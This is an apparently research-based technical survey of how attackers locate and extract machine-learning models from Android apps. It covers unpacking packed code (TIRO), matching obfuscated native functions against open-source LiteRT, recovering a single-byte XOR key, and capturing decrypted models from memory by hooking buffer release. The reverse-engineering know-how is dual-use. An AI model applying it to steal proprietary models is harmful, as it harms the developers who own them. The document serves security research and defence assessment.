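The results by category are more informative about a loader. Including the constants, Harvester resolved 605 of 641 reflective calls and 120 of 136 file accesses. But 626 of the reflective calls came from three samples in two malware families, so the high rate for reflection mainly shows that Harvester could handle the obfuscation in those two families.

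In another test, the researchers measured how many of the places where 150 malware samples send text messages each tool could reach. Harvester reached 83.4 per cent. The best automatic testing tool, which operates an app by generating taps and other events, reached 22.3 per cent, and just opening and closing the app reached 14.1 per cent. The gap would probably matter less to someone attacking the card scanner, because they already know that opening the payment screen makes the app load its model, whereas malware may wait for a reboot or a command from a server.

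Recovering the hidden calls can make other tools far more effective. FlowDroid, a static analyser that traces private data through an app, found 9 leaks in one heavily obfuscated malware sample. After Harvester replaced the reflective calls with direct ones, FlowDroid found 26. An attacker could prepare an app for DeMistify in the same way, although nobody appears to have measured how well this combination works.

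Harvester can extract keys as well as names. Rasthofer and colleagues used it to recover the key with which WhatsApp encrypted its stored messages at the time, by logging the value the app passed to Java's standard class for secret keys. The same attack would work on an app that decrypts its model in Java code with a key stored in the package. The attacker would get both the encrypted file's name and its key without reading the decryption routine.

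### Packed code

A packer hides the loader's code completely. It encrypts the app's DEX bytecode, stores the result as a data file in the APK, and adds a small start-up class called a stub. When the user opens the app, the stub decrypts the file and passes the bytecode to one of Android's class loaders, which makes the app's classes available to the runtime. The stub often deletes the decrypted file immediately afterwards. Packing is a form of dynamic code loading, which apps can also use without a packer, for instance to run code downloaded from a server.

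In the packed shopping app, a static analyser finds the stub, some of the packer's native code, and a file of apparently random bytes. It does not find `CardScanner`, `d.a` or the reflective call. The manifest still lists the payment screen, but the visible bytecode has no class for it. *Tackling runtime-based obfuscation in Android with TIRO* (Wong and Lie, 2018) describes a packed app whose visible bytecode was a single class.

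Packing doesn't necessarily hide the model. If the packer encrypts only the bytecode, `card_digits.tflite` and `libcardscan.so` remain in the archive, and the attacker can copy the model without unpacking anything. DeMistify's first stage would probably still work, but its second needs the Java classes, which the packer has encrypted.

To recover the code, an attacker can let the stub unpack the bytecode and then copy it from memory. Several published unpackers do this, and Wong and Lie compare them. DexHunter and Android-unpacker identify the code to copy by values specific to known packers. PackerGrind and AppSpear monitor a set of methods that a packer is expected to use. DroidUnpack emulates the whole system and extracts the code from the emulator. A tool that relies on features of known packers may need an update whenever a packer changes.

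Packers have responded by interfering with Android's runtime, which Wong and Lie call runtime-based obfuscation. In the most common form, the packer first loads a harmless DEX file. Android represents the loaded file with an object, and one of the object's fields leads to the bytecode in memory. The packer changes this field to lead to hidden bytecode instead, so an analyst who saved the file when the app loaded it would have a decoy. Other variants redirect a single class or method, or overwrite a method's instructions after the runtime has loaded them.

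Wong and Lie built TIRO, which stands for target, instrument, run and observe, to detect and undo such changes. It first uses static analysis to find places where obfuscation may occur, such as reflective calls and calls into native code. It inserts observation code there and into the Android runtime. It then runs the app with inputs designed to reach those places, and records which methods the app actually calls and which bytecode it executes. Finally, it adds these findings to its static analysis and repeats the process, because unpacked code often contains another layer of obfuscation. All the samples Wong and Lie examined closely had between two and four layers.

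A packer must use native code to alter the runtime's data, so TIRO compares the data before and after each stretch of native code instead of watching every method for changes. It also has to get past packers' checks for modified code, which 21 of 34 samples in the main test performed. When these apps inspected themselves, TIRO gave them the original code, while the runtime executed the modified version.

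Google's Android malware team supplied the 34 samples, which came from 22 obfuscation tools, and checked the results. TIRO recovered the hidden code in 32 of them. The other two tried to fetch their code from a server that was no longer running. In one sample, packed with a tool from Tencent, static analysis found 3 calls to sensitive Android functions before TIRO ran and 504 afterwards.

Wong and Lie also ran TIRO on 2,000 samples submitted in January 2018 to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and found runtime-based obfuscation in 80 per cent. They had searched for samples that VirusTotal labelled as obfuscated or packed, so the figure doesn't apply to malware in general or to ordinary apps. It also measures how often TIRO detected such obfuscation, not how often it recovered the code.

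The success rate of about 94 per cent on the 34 samples dates from 2018. Wong and Lie used Android 4.4, 5.1 and 6.0 because many packers depended on internal details that changed between versions, and some samples crashed on every version except the one they were made for. Both the runtime and the packers have changed since, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would handle an app packed today.

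In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied apps that use machine learning. A few of the model owners had encrypted both the code and the model files, but the researchers still extracted these models unencrypted from the memory of the running apps. They did not have to unpack the code and trace the loader first, because their tool looked for the decrypted model itself.

### Where recovery stays hard

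An unpacker that copies memory only once works only if all the code is there at that moment. Some packers defeat such unpackers by restoring each method only when the app is about to use it. Wong and Lie found a sample that restored its methods one at a time as the runtime loaded them. In other samples, restoring one class damaged the data that described another, so no single copy of the memory contained a valid DEX file. TIRO succeeded with these samples because it saved each piece as it appeared. A packer could also overwrite the same method several times, with different instructions for each call.

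If the packed shopping app used this technique, an attacker who copied its memory at start-up might find an empty `CardScanner`. He could open the payment screen and copy the memory again, or record each method as the runtime receives it. Either way, he would have to unpack only the methods the scanner uses, which is less work than recovering the whole app.

A second difficulty is code that never runs during a test, because neither TIRO nor a memory copy can reveal code that the app has not yet decrypted. TIRO calculates inputs that should trigger the hidden code, but it can't trace paths inside native code, which packers use heavily. Most loaders are easier to trigger than hidden malware because users must be able to reach the feature that needs the model. An app could still load a second model only for certain countries or account types, and an attacker might never see it.

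An app can also block its model from loading when it detects a debugger, an emulator or an instrumentation tool. *ARAP* (2024) studies such checks in 117,171 benign and malicious apps from 2016 to 2023, and *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools to Combat Anti-Runtime Analysis* (2025) examines how well current tools handle them. According to the security company Quarkslab, each check has a known workaround, and developers keep adding new checks. Its 2026 article, which summarises a 2025 survey by Blazquez and Tapiador, still lists automated deobfuscation as an open problem.

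Code that the phone never restores to DEX bytecode may be the hardest to recover. In code virtualization, an obfuscator translates a method into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter that runs them. Obfuscators can do the same to machine code. Quarkslab explains that someone who disassembles such a method sees only the interpreter. They have to work out what each invented instruction does and then translate the method back, and the instructions often change from one build of an app to the next. Copying the memory doesn't help much, because it contains the method only in translated form.

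If the developer virtualized the constructor of `CardScanner`, the attacker could no longer read how it checks the licence or decrypts the file name. But the interpreter would still have to call Android's functions to open the asset and pass the model's bytes to `loadModel`. Wong and Lie expect TIRO to observe an interpreter's calls to Android's own functions, because these pass through the runtime like any others, though none of their published results tests this. An attacker who records the calls could therefore learn which file the app opens, and when, without understanding the invented instructions.

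## Hiding the loader in native code

The card scanner loads its model in `libcardscan.so`, so hiding the Java code does not hide the loading call. Apps usually load models in native code because most inference frameworks are native libraries. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* that the code for each operation in a model has to be highly optimised for the phone's hardware, so it makes little sense for every company to write its own. Most developers therefore use one of a few frameworks, most of which are open source.

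An ordinary build leaves many names and messages in the machine code. A developer can remove them, and can also rewrite the code to make it harder to follow. Attackers counter both measures mainly by comparing the library with a public copy of the framework.

### Removing names and messages

File names are the easiest clue to remove. As Android Developers explains, Java code loads `libcardscan.so` by passing the text `cardscan` to `System.loadLibrary`, so the developer can name the file `libx.so` and pass `x` instead. Renaming `libcardscan.so` doesn't disguise LiteRT, whose library is a separate file that `libcardscan.so` lists by name as a dependency.

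Static linking removes both clues. The linker, the build tool that combines compiled code, copies the parts of LiteRT that the app uses into `libcardscan.so`. The package then contains no separate LiteRT library, and the scanner no longer has to call LiteRT's functions by name.

The names may still be in the merged file, however. A native library can contain two lists of names, or symbols. One is for debugging, and Android's build tools normally strip it from the released app. The other lists the functions that the library offers to other files or needs from them. Stripping does not remove this second list because the phone uses it to connect the files.

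To shorten the second list, Android Developers' *Control symbol visibility* recommends a version script, which tells the linker which functions to export and hides all the others. A common alternative is a compiler setting that hides symbols by default, but it doesn't hide those in statically linked libraries. A developer who relied on it could merge LiteRT into `libcardscan.so` and still export LiteRT's function names.

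The JNI functions need separate treatment because the runtime has to be able to find them. According to Android's notes on its sample projects, the template in Google's Android Studio typically creates functions with long names beginning with `Java_`. LiteRT's Java interface has used such names too. A source listing on a Chinese developer's blog, *TFLite数据结构*, contains one ending in `NativeInterpreterWrapper_createInterpreter`.

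A developer can avoid exporting these names by registering the functions at run time. When the app loads the library, the runtime calls `JNI_OnLoad`, which can call `RegisterNatives` with a table that matches Java methods to native functions. The entry for `loadModel` would look like this:

```c
{ "loadModel", "([B)V", f }
```

The entry contains the method's name, a code indicating that the method takes a byte array and returns nothing, and the address of the native function. That function doesn't need an exported name, so DeMistify's search for names beginning with `Java_` would find nothing in this library.

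Google recommends all of this for ordinary apps. Its ideal is an app with a single native library that includes everything it depends on and exports only `JNI_OnLoad`. Google's reasons are smaller files, faster loading and fewer accidental dependencies between libraries, so any protection is a side effect, as it is with R8's renaming.

Run-time registration still leaves the name `loadModel` in the library as text. The developer can encrypt the name but must decrypt it before calling `RegisterNatives`, so an attacker who records that call gets the method's name and the address of its code. The call is also easy to recognise in a stripped library, because native code reaches JNI's functions through a table of addresses and `RegisterNatives` always has the same position in it.

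That leaves LiteRT's error messages, which both keyword tools and DeMistify's classifier look for. Since the source code is public, the developer can delete the messages and rebuild the framework, but this makes faults harder to diagnose. The developer can instead encrypt the messages and have the library decrypt each one only when it is needed. An attacker who simply runs the scanner may then never see most of them, because a working scanner produces few errors.

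### Flattening a function

Suppose the developer has encrypted the card scanner's model with a simple XOR and written this native function to decrypt and load it. `open_model` stands for the LiteRT function that receives the model.

```c
int load(uint8_t *p, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        p[i] ^= 75;
    if (memcmp(p + 4, "TFL3", 4) != 0)
        return -1;
    return open_model(p, n);
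}
```

The function decrypts every byte in a loop, checks for the four letters that identify a LiteRT model, and makes the call that loads the model. An analyst could recognise this sequence even without names.

Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a function's instructions run. An obfuscator first splits the function into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions with no branches inside them. *Identifying Obfuscated Code through Graph-Based Semantic Analysis of Binary Code* (2025) describes flattening as putting all the blocks at the same level and adding a dispatcher that runs them in the right order.

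```c
int f(uint8_t *p, size_t n) {
    size_t i = 0;
    int r = -1, s = 7;
    for (;;) {
        switch (s) {
        case 2: p[i] ^= 75; i++; s = 7; break;
        case 4: r = g(p, n); s = 5; break;
        case 5: return r;
        case 7: s = (i < n) ? 2 : 9; break;
        case 9: s = memcmp(p + 4, "TFL3", 4) ? 5 : 4; break;
        }
    }
}
```

The variable `s` determines which block runs next. It starts at 7, so the function first tests whether any bytes remain. If they do, the function goes to block 2, decrypts one byte and returns to block 7. When none remain, it goes to block 9, which checks the identifier, then to block 4, which makes the model-loading call, and finally to block 5. A diagram of the function now shows every block branching from the same `switch`, which hides the loop and the order of the check and the call.

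An opaque predicate is a condition whose result is known to the obfuscator but hard for an analyser to work out. For example, `n * (n + 1)` is even for any whole number `n`, so the developer could change the end of block 7 to go to a new block whenever the product is odd. The new block would never run, but an analyser that doesn't know the rule has to treat it as code that might run. Obfuscator-LLVM, a free tool that most of the studies below use, has an option called bogus control flow that inserts such unreachable blocks. It can also flatten functions, and its instruction substitution option replaces simple arithmetic with longer sequences of instructions that give the same result.

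Obfuscators can also virtualize `load`, just as they can a Java method. Decrypting a byte might then take four invented instructions: fetch the byte, fetch the number 75, combine the two, and store the result. A disassembler shows these instructions only as data.

### Undoing flattening, or avoiding it

Anyone can unflatten the example above by noting which values each block assigns to `s`. Obfuscators make this harder by using large numbers and calculating them in several steps. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) uses a function like this, whose state variable starts at 0x64fd8a96, to test whether language models can recover the original code. xAI's Grok 2 found the correct arithmetic but matched it to the wrong conditions in three of four cases.

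This is one attempt on one function by a model that is now old, so it doesn't give a success rate for current tools. The kind of mistake matters more, because it would make a rebuilt version of the function give wrong answers but might not prevent someone from decrypting the card scanner's model. Decryption would mainly require the arithmetic in block 2, which Grok 2 got right.

An attacker who only wants to locate the loader may not need to unflatten or devirtualize anything. However `load` is obfuscated, it still has to call LiteRT. Developers are unlikely to virtualize the whole framework, because every camera frame passes through it and interpreted code is slow. If they leave LiteRT as ordinary machine code, the attacker can look for the LiteRT function that `load` calls.

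### Comparing the library with its source

Because LiteRT is open source, the attacker can compile it himself and keep all the names, which gives him a labelled copy of the function he is looking for. *QBinDiff* (Cohen, David and colleagues, 2024) lists identifying statically linked libraries and transferring names between versions of a program among the ordinary uses of binary comparison tools.

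Most recent tools turn each function into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that functions which do the same thing get similar vectors. For a function in the app with vector **a** and one in the attacker's copy with vector **b**, the usual measure of similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The tool compares `open_model` with every function in `libcardscan.so` and ranks them. The attacker checks the best few, for instance by recording their arguments while the scanner starts. The right one receives the address and length of the model.

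If this works, he has no reason to reverse the obfuscation. *Translingual Obfuscation* (2016) treats comparison as a form of deobfuscation for the same reason. A high similarity score connects the obfuscated program to its original, so in a sense the comparison tool has already undone the obfuscation.

Attackers can also identify the framework before looking for particular functions. *LibDB* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for public libraries that have lost their symbols or that a developer has merged with other code. The detector uses text strings and exported names where they exist, and also compares the contents of functions and the pattern of calls between them.

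### How well matching works

Obfuscation used to defeat most comparison tools. In *ORCAS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their tool of the same name and seven earlier ones on four open-source utilities, including the archiving program Tar. They compiled each utility with and without Obfuscator-LLVM, then gave the tools 100 mismatched pairs of functions for every matching pair. A perfect tool would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.01. The table shows the scores for ORCAS and four of the other tools.

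| Tool | Instruction substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAS | 0.966 | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.865 |
| HermesSim | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.764 |
| GMN | 0.533 | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.144 |
| jTrans | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| CRABS-former | 0.708 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

CRABS-former did hardly better than guessing when all three transformations were applied together. ORCAS and HermesSim did far better because they rely less on the order of a function's blocks, which flattening changes, and more on how instructions depend on one another. In the card scanner, for example, block 2 still stores the old byte combined with 75, wherever the block appears.

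ORCAS also records which blocks dominate others. A block dominates another if every path from the start of the function to the second block passes through the first. Wang and colleagues found that these relations change less than the ordinary control flow, by 23.6 per cent in the largest functions. But when they removed the relations from ORCAS, its scores fell by only 1.6 to 4.0 per cent. Most of its resistance to obfuscation must therefore come from something else, probably the dependencies between instructions.

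Finding one function in a large library is harder than judging pairs of functions. In another test, Wang and colleagues searched for functions among up to 2,000 candidates, mixing obfuscation settings, optimisation levels and two types of processor. ORCAS ranked the right function first 94.6 per cent of the time with 10 candidates and 65.3 per cent of the time with 2,000. HermesSim ranked it first 55.7 per cent of the time with 2,000.

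The attacker's chances are better than this figure, because he can check results below the top one and can start from any function near the loader. `open_model` calls several other functions in LiteRT, and they call more. If each of five neighbouring functions had a 65.3 per cent chance of coming first in its own search, and the chances were independent, the probability of missing all five would be about 0.5 per cent. The true risk of failure is higher, because the developer compiled and obfuscated the library's functions together, so their chances are not independent.

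Wang and colleagues' search for functions with known security flaws is closer to the attacker's task. They used an obfuscated copy of each flawed function to look for ten versions of it in collections of 18,719 to 57,673 functions. For one of the eight flaws, which was in the image library OpenJPEG, the ten best results contained all ten versions. However, to make the flawed functions easier to locate, the researchers had stopped the compiler from copying small functions into their callers, which it does in a normal release build. All the obfuscated code also came from Obfuscator-LLVM, and the search tool might do worse on code from a commercial obfuscator.

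### Compilers and optimisation levels

Compilers also make matching harder, even when nobody is trying to hide the code. The same source code can produce different machine code depending on the compiler, its version, and how much it optimises for speed. When Wang and colleagues varied the optimisation level but kept the same type of processor, ORCAS ranked the right function first among 2,000 candidates in 60.4 per cent of searches. Some of those functions were also obfuscated, so the figure doesn't isolate the compiler's effect.

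*VEXIR2Vec* (2023) tested function matching on unobfuscated code, using five sets of utilities compiled for different processors with optimisation switched off. Its tool found 85 to 95 per cent of the matching functions, compared with 43 to 78 per cent for BinDiff, an older and widely used tool. Of the matches the newer tool reported, 79 to 94 per cent were correct. An attacker can avoid having to match code across processors by compiling LiteRT for the same processor as the Android app's library.

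An attacker who compiles LiteRT himself can't be sure of choosing the same compiler settings as the app's developer. *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* (2021) argues that most evaluations use only a compiler's standard optimisation levels and so underestimate how much a compiler can change the code. *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (2026) adds that native libraries in mobile apps typically mix code from several optimisation levels. Its tool estimates the level for each piece of a library, which could help the attacker decide which versions of LiteRT to compile, but it skips heavily obfuscated libraries.

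### Obfuscation aimed at the matching tools

Most of these results come from obfuscation that was not designed to defeat similarity tools, but *Khaos* (2023) describes an obfuscator that was. It moves code between functions by splitting some and merging others, so a function in the app may not correspond to any single function in the original. This reduced the accuracy of five comparison tools to below 19 per cent. *Khaos* predates the current versions of ORCAS and HermesSim, and Wang and colleagues did not test against it.

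Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, made 9,565 altered versions of 620 programs to test six similarity tools. Each tool's weaknesses depended on its design. BinShot, which ignores control flow, was vulnerable to simple block reordering, while Gemini and Genius, which use control flow, were more resistant. Four of the six read only a limited amount of each function, such as the first few hundred instructions or a sample of them.

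Uhm and colleagues also made unrelated functions look alike to a tool. Their best attack of this kind succeeded every time and added 14.75 instructions on average. A developer could use the same technique to add decoys that resemble `open_model` to `libcardscan.so`. But the researchers could query each tool repeatedly while they adjusted the code, whereas a developer has to release the app without knowing which tool an attacker will use. The attacker can also try several tools, or rule out the decoys by checking which function receives the model.

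### Constants and system calls

The flattened function still contains `TFL3`, an identifier that LiteRT checks for when it opens a model. An attacker can search the library for these four characters and see which function uses them. Guyomard and colleagues used the same identifier to find the model of SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in images, among the service's downloaded files. They list a similar marker for ExecuTorch.

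Model files also refer to operations by number. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) shows that LiteRT, then called TensorFlow Lite, gives each built-in operation a number, such as 3 for two-dimensional convolution. The library therefore has to link each number to the code for that operation. The developer can change the numbers or the identifier, but then has to change the model file to match.

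Calls to functions outside the library are another clue. Obfuscators normally leave the names of standard functions such as `memcmp` unchanged because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the phone needs those names to link the library to the functions. In the card scanner, `memcmp` is a weak clue, since most programs compare pieces of memory. `AAssetManager_open`, Android's native function for opening an asset, is a stronger one, and an app may import it if its native code opens the model itself.

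Rimsa, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Diffing via Library Signatures*, identify programs by the sequence of such outside calls. On a set of standard command-line utilities, their tool remained accurate against Khaos and Obfuscator-LLVM, and outperformed BinDiff and two other comparison tools. This is evidence that moving and flattening code does little to disguise the calls it makes to the rest of the system. The method might work less well on `libcardscan.so`, because once LiteRT is statically linked, the scanner's calls to it stay inside the library.

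A developer can also disguise the remaining calls. The library can include its own version of a simple function like `memcmp`, or look up `AAssetManager_open` at run time from an encrypted name. An attacker watching the running app would still see Android open the asset.

### Public and proprietary frameworks

No published study appears to have tested function matching on an inference framework. The nearest evidence concerns models that a special compiler has turned into machine code. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model and observations of the running program to identify the mathematical operations in such code. It correctly identified 99.22 per cent of operations in code compiled with TVM and 97.62 per cent in code compiled with GLOW. These programs were not obfuscated, and calculations such as convolution are very distinctive, whereas a function that opens a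 model file looks much more like ordinary code.

Matching could be easier in LiteRT than in the utilities that researchers usually test, because an attacker can use the large framework's many internal calls to confirm a match. It could also be harder, because a framework contains many near-identical functions that do the same calculation on different number types.

Guyomard and colleagues, who work for a company that sells protection for models, say an attacker can find an open-source framework's loading function fairly easily, even if the library doesn't export it. They didn't need to do this for SafetyCore, however, because its model was an unencrypted file. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *DynaMO* that attackers can use LiteRT's public source to find the code that loads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without understanding the rest of the library.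 Their own attack tool looks for the names of operations in the names of the functions that run, so stripping and hiding the symbols would probably obstruct it.

With a proprietary framework, the attacker has no source code to compile and compare with the library. He also can't look up the format its models take in memory, as Nayan and colleagues note he can for well-known frameworks. He has to work out what the functions do from the library itself. Flattening and virtualization should slow him down more than they would with an open-source framework, because he can't get around them by matching the functions to known ones.

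This advantage is weaker if the framework is part of a commercial SDK. The same library may then appear in many apps, and an attacker who has analysed it once can use his notes as a reference for the others. Some of those apps may contain an older or less carefully protected version. A company that writes a framework for a single app avoids this problem but has to write and optimise all the mathematical code itself.

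## Getting the model without finding the loading call

An attacker who only wants a copy of the card scanner's model may not need to find `load` or `open_model`. He can copy the model file from the package or, if the file is encrypted, capture the decrypted model from memory.

Sun and colleagues tried both routes. Their tool ModelXRay scans app packages, and ModelXtractor captures models from the memory of running apps. They kept both tools simple to find out what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do. The apps they studied date from 2020 or earlier.

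### Scanning the package

Like Xu and colleagues' tool, ModelXRay searches an app's native libraries for framework names, such as "tensorflow", "ncnn" or "sensetime". It then identifies possible model files by their suffix or a word in their path, so it would find a file with a meaningless name in a folder called `models`. Searching by suffix alone would miss many models. Of 100 apps the researchers checked by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common suffix for models in Google Play apps was the uninformative `.bin`. The tool then discards files of 8 kilobytes or less, files with unlikely suffixes such as `.jpg`, and all files from apps without a machine-learning library.

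ModelXRay does not examine the DEX bytecode, so renaming classes or encrypting Java strings has no effect on it. But if a developer removed every trace of LiteRT's name from the native library `libcardscan.so`, the tool might classify the app as having no machine-learning library and discard `card_digits.tflite`. A person looking through the package would still see the file.

To decide whether a model is encrypted, ModelXRay measures the file's entropy, which describes how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of bytes with the value *i*, the entropy is

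*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

which reaches its maximum of 8 when all the values are equally common. Good encryption makes a file look random, so its entropy comes close to 8. Unencrypted models in the study typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. ModelXRay treats a model as encrypted if it scores at least 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which can also score highly.

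This test misses weak encryption. XOR with a single-byte key, as in the card scanner, swaps each byte value for another but keeps the same set of frequencies, so the entropy doesn't change. ModelXRay would count the scanner's model as unprotected, which is nearly true, because an attacker can decrypt it without reading any code. The fifth byte of a LiteRT model is the letter "T", which has the code 84. If the fifth byte of the encrypted file is 31, the key is 31 XOR 84, or 75.

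Sun and colleagues tested ModelXRay on 219 apps with machine learning and 219 without. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the apps with machine learning, all of which used frameworks not in its keyword list. The researchers report a miss rate of 6.8 per cent, but they divide the 30 misses by all 438 apps. The rate is 13.7 per cent when only the 219 apps with machine learning are counted.

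They then ran it on 46,753 apps from three stores. The breakdown of encrypted apps comes from Sun and colleagues' conference slides.

| App store | Apps scanned | Apps with on-device models | Apps with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 47 (26%) |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 78 (49%) |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 (66%) |
| Total | 46,753 | 1,468 | 866 (59%) |

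The other 602 apps, or 41 per cent, left their models unprotected. More than three-quarters of the apps with models came from one Chinese store, so that store largely determines the overall percentage. On Google Play, 74 per cent of the apps with models left them unprotected. Obfuscating the loading code could not have stopped anyone copying these models.

Scanning an app's package won't find a model that the app downloads later. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model, and inferred that these apps downloaded theirs. They couldn't identify such apps from the code, partly because the download takes only a few lines and partly because the packages were obfuscated. Obfuscation hindered the researchers, but someone attacking a single app could use the feature that relies on the model once and look for the new file.

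### Five ways to capture a model

ModelXtractor targets encrypted models. It takes the names of the framework and the model file from ModelXRay, runs the app on a phone, and uses dynamic instrumentation to watch the app's memory. Sun and colleagues gave it a default strategy and four alternatives.

| Strategy | What ModelXtractor does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer release (default) | Copies large buffers just before the app releases them | The app never releases the buffer, manages its own memory, or runs the model in JavaScript |
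| Heap search | Copies the heap, the region where an app keeps most of its working data, while the feature is in use | The attacker can't recognise the model's format |
| Loading function | Intercepts a framework function such as `loadModel` | Obfuscated framework code |
| Decryption function | Intercepts the function that decrypts the model | Obfuscated framework code |
| Custom release function | Intercepts the app's own function for releasing memory | The attacker hasn't identified that function |

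The default works because an app has finished loading and decrypting a model by the time it releases the buffer. Most native code releases memory through `free`. This function belongs to Android's C library, so an obfuscator normally can't rename it, just as it can't rename `memcmp`. The attacker doesn't need to know which function loaded the model, or even which library contains that function.

Intercepting every release of memory would slow an app greatly, so ModelXtractor waits until the app has loaded its machine-learning library and ignores buffers below a minimum size. It gets the buffer sizes by also intercepting the functions that reserve memory.

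The loading and decryption strategies depend on lists of function names that Sun and colleagues compiled by hand. They state that neither strategy works on obfuscated framework code, so obfuscation has a clear effect on these two. An attacker could try to find the renamed function by comparing the library with a public copy, but would have little reason to if the default strategy had already recovered the model.

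### Recognising the model

An app releases many buffers, and the heap contains much more than a model, so the attacker has to identify the model's data. Known formats make this easy. Most of the frameworks in the study stored their models as Protobuf, a general format for structured data from Google. A Protobuf model usually contains words that describe its layers, such as "conv1" and "relu", which show that a buffer holds a model. To find where the model begins, ModelXtractor looks for the code of its first field, which usually contains the model's name. This code is the field's number times 8, plus a number for the type of data, so a first field that contains text has the code 1 × 8 + 2 = 10.

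When the model's format is unknown, ModelXtractor looks for a buffer the same size as the encrypted file. Programmers almost always allocate that much memory for the decrypted data, because it is always enough and saves a calculation. Sun and colleagues found the method fairly reliable in practice.

A buffer of the right size could still mislead the researchers, however. One lending app had an encrypted 1.3-megabyte file for reading identity cards, and ModelXtractor captured a buffer of exactly that size. The buffer contained an archive of several files, one of which was itself encrypted. The developer had encrypted each model separately, packed the models together, and encrypted the package again. The researchers later found a 246-kilobyte buffer that matched the inner file and contained a decrypted model. Each layer of encryption made the captured data harder to identify, but the app still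 had to remove every layer before it could use the model.

### Eighteen models from 29 apps

Sun and colleagues analysed 82 apps that ModelXRay had classed as having encrypted models. They picked 23 at random from the 47 on Google Play and chose 59 from the 819 in the Chinese stores, favouring widely shared models and a variety of apps. They triggered the machine-learning feature in 29 of the 82 apps and extracted models from 18.

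| Framework | Triggered | Extracted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| TensorFlow | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Caffe | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NCNN | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LiteRT | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Published total | 29 | 18 | 11 |

The researchers give the success rate as 66 per cent, but 18 of 29 is 62 per cent. The rows for triggered and extracted models add up to 30 and 19, each one more than the published total. This may explain the higher percentage, because 19 of 29 is 66 per cent. The separate accounts of the two groups of apps give nine successes each, which supports the total of 18.

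Even without these discrepancies, the figure would be imprecise. If the 29 apps were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 77 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose the Chinese apps for their popular models and could test only the features they managed to trigger.

The 53 apps in which they triggered nothing are weak evidence of how well encryption or obfuscation worked. Many of the Chinese apps belonged to banks or lenders and required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. These requirements can keep out a researcher testing dozens of apps, but might not stop an attacker who already has an account with the one app he wants to attack.

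Sun and colleagues list which strategy worked for 15 of the apps, leaving out some apps that contained the same models as others. Twelve models came from released buffers and one from a heap search, so the attacker needed no framework function names in 13 of the 15 cases. The other two apps each required a named function, one for loading and one for decryption.

The named functions might still have worked in those 13 apps. ModelXtractor tried the default first and used the alternatives only when the default didn't work. The list shows how often an attacker can do without the names, but not how often obfuscation had hidden them.

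### The 11 misses

Sun and colleagues attribute the 11 missed models to the limits of their strategies, without saying which limit applied to which model. Some apps may have managed their own memory or kept the model's buffer until the test ended, and in those apps obfuscation may have blocked the loading and decryption strategies. Obfuscation could have contributed to any number of the 11 misses, including none.

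The three NCNN models suggest another explanation. NCNN can convert a model into a form with no readable text, which would remove the words that ModelXtractor uses to recognise Protobuf. The tool may have captured the right memory without anyone recognising the model in it. In that case, the protection would have come from converting the model file rather than from obfuscating the code.

Of the 23 Google Play apps in the same study, nine yielded models, two turned out not to use encryption, and one had no machine learning. Extraction failed for the other 11 because the researchers couldn't install the app, couldn't instrument it, or didn't trigger the feature. These 11 apps are not the same group as the 11 missed models. By subtraction, seven of the missed models were in Chinese apps and four in Google Play apps, but it is unclear which of these reasons, if any, applies to those four.

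### An encrypted loader that did not hide the model

One app shows how little a hidden loader may matter. It used a commercial kit for reading text from images and kept its TensorFlow models in a folder called `encrypted_models`. The default strategy found nothing. The researchers then investigated by hand and found that the app ran its models in a customised WebView, the component that lets an Android app display web pages. At run time, the app loaded an encrypted JavaScript program into the WebView, and this program decrypted and ran the models.

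Searching the app's DEX bytecode or native libraries for the usual loading call would have been of little use, because the code that loaded the model was encrypted JavaScript. The buffer-release strategy also failed, because a JavaScript engine reclaims memory automatically, so there may be no ordinary call to `free` when the program finishes with a model.

The models were still in memory in TensorFlow's usual format. Sun and colleagues copied the heap while the app was using the models, found the Protobuf data, and read out the weights. They did not have to decrypt or understand the JavaScript.

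This is a single app, and its standard model format helped the researchers recognise the models on the heap. They would have had trouble doing so if the developer had also used a private format.

### From a copy to a usable model

A captured model may be of little use until the attacker knows what to feed it and what its outputs mean. Nayan and colleagues point out that working this out may still require understanding the app's code. The card scanner's model might need images of a certain size, with pixel brightness scaled in a certain way. If the Java code that prepares the images is heavily obfuscated, the attacker could have the weights and still get wrong digits.

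A copied model is harder to use when its inputs are unusual. Sun and colleagues found that more than 81 per cent of the apps in their study contained models that an attacker could use directly, because the models took ordinary inputs such as images and ran on common frameworks. The hardest case was a malware detector whose developer had left the model file unencrypted but had encrypted the description of its inputs, a list of more than 1,000 features of an app. The model was useless without this list, which the researchers recovered by intercepting the decryption functions.

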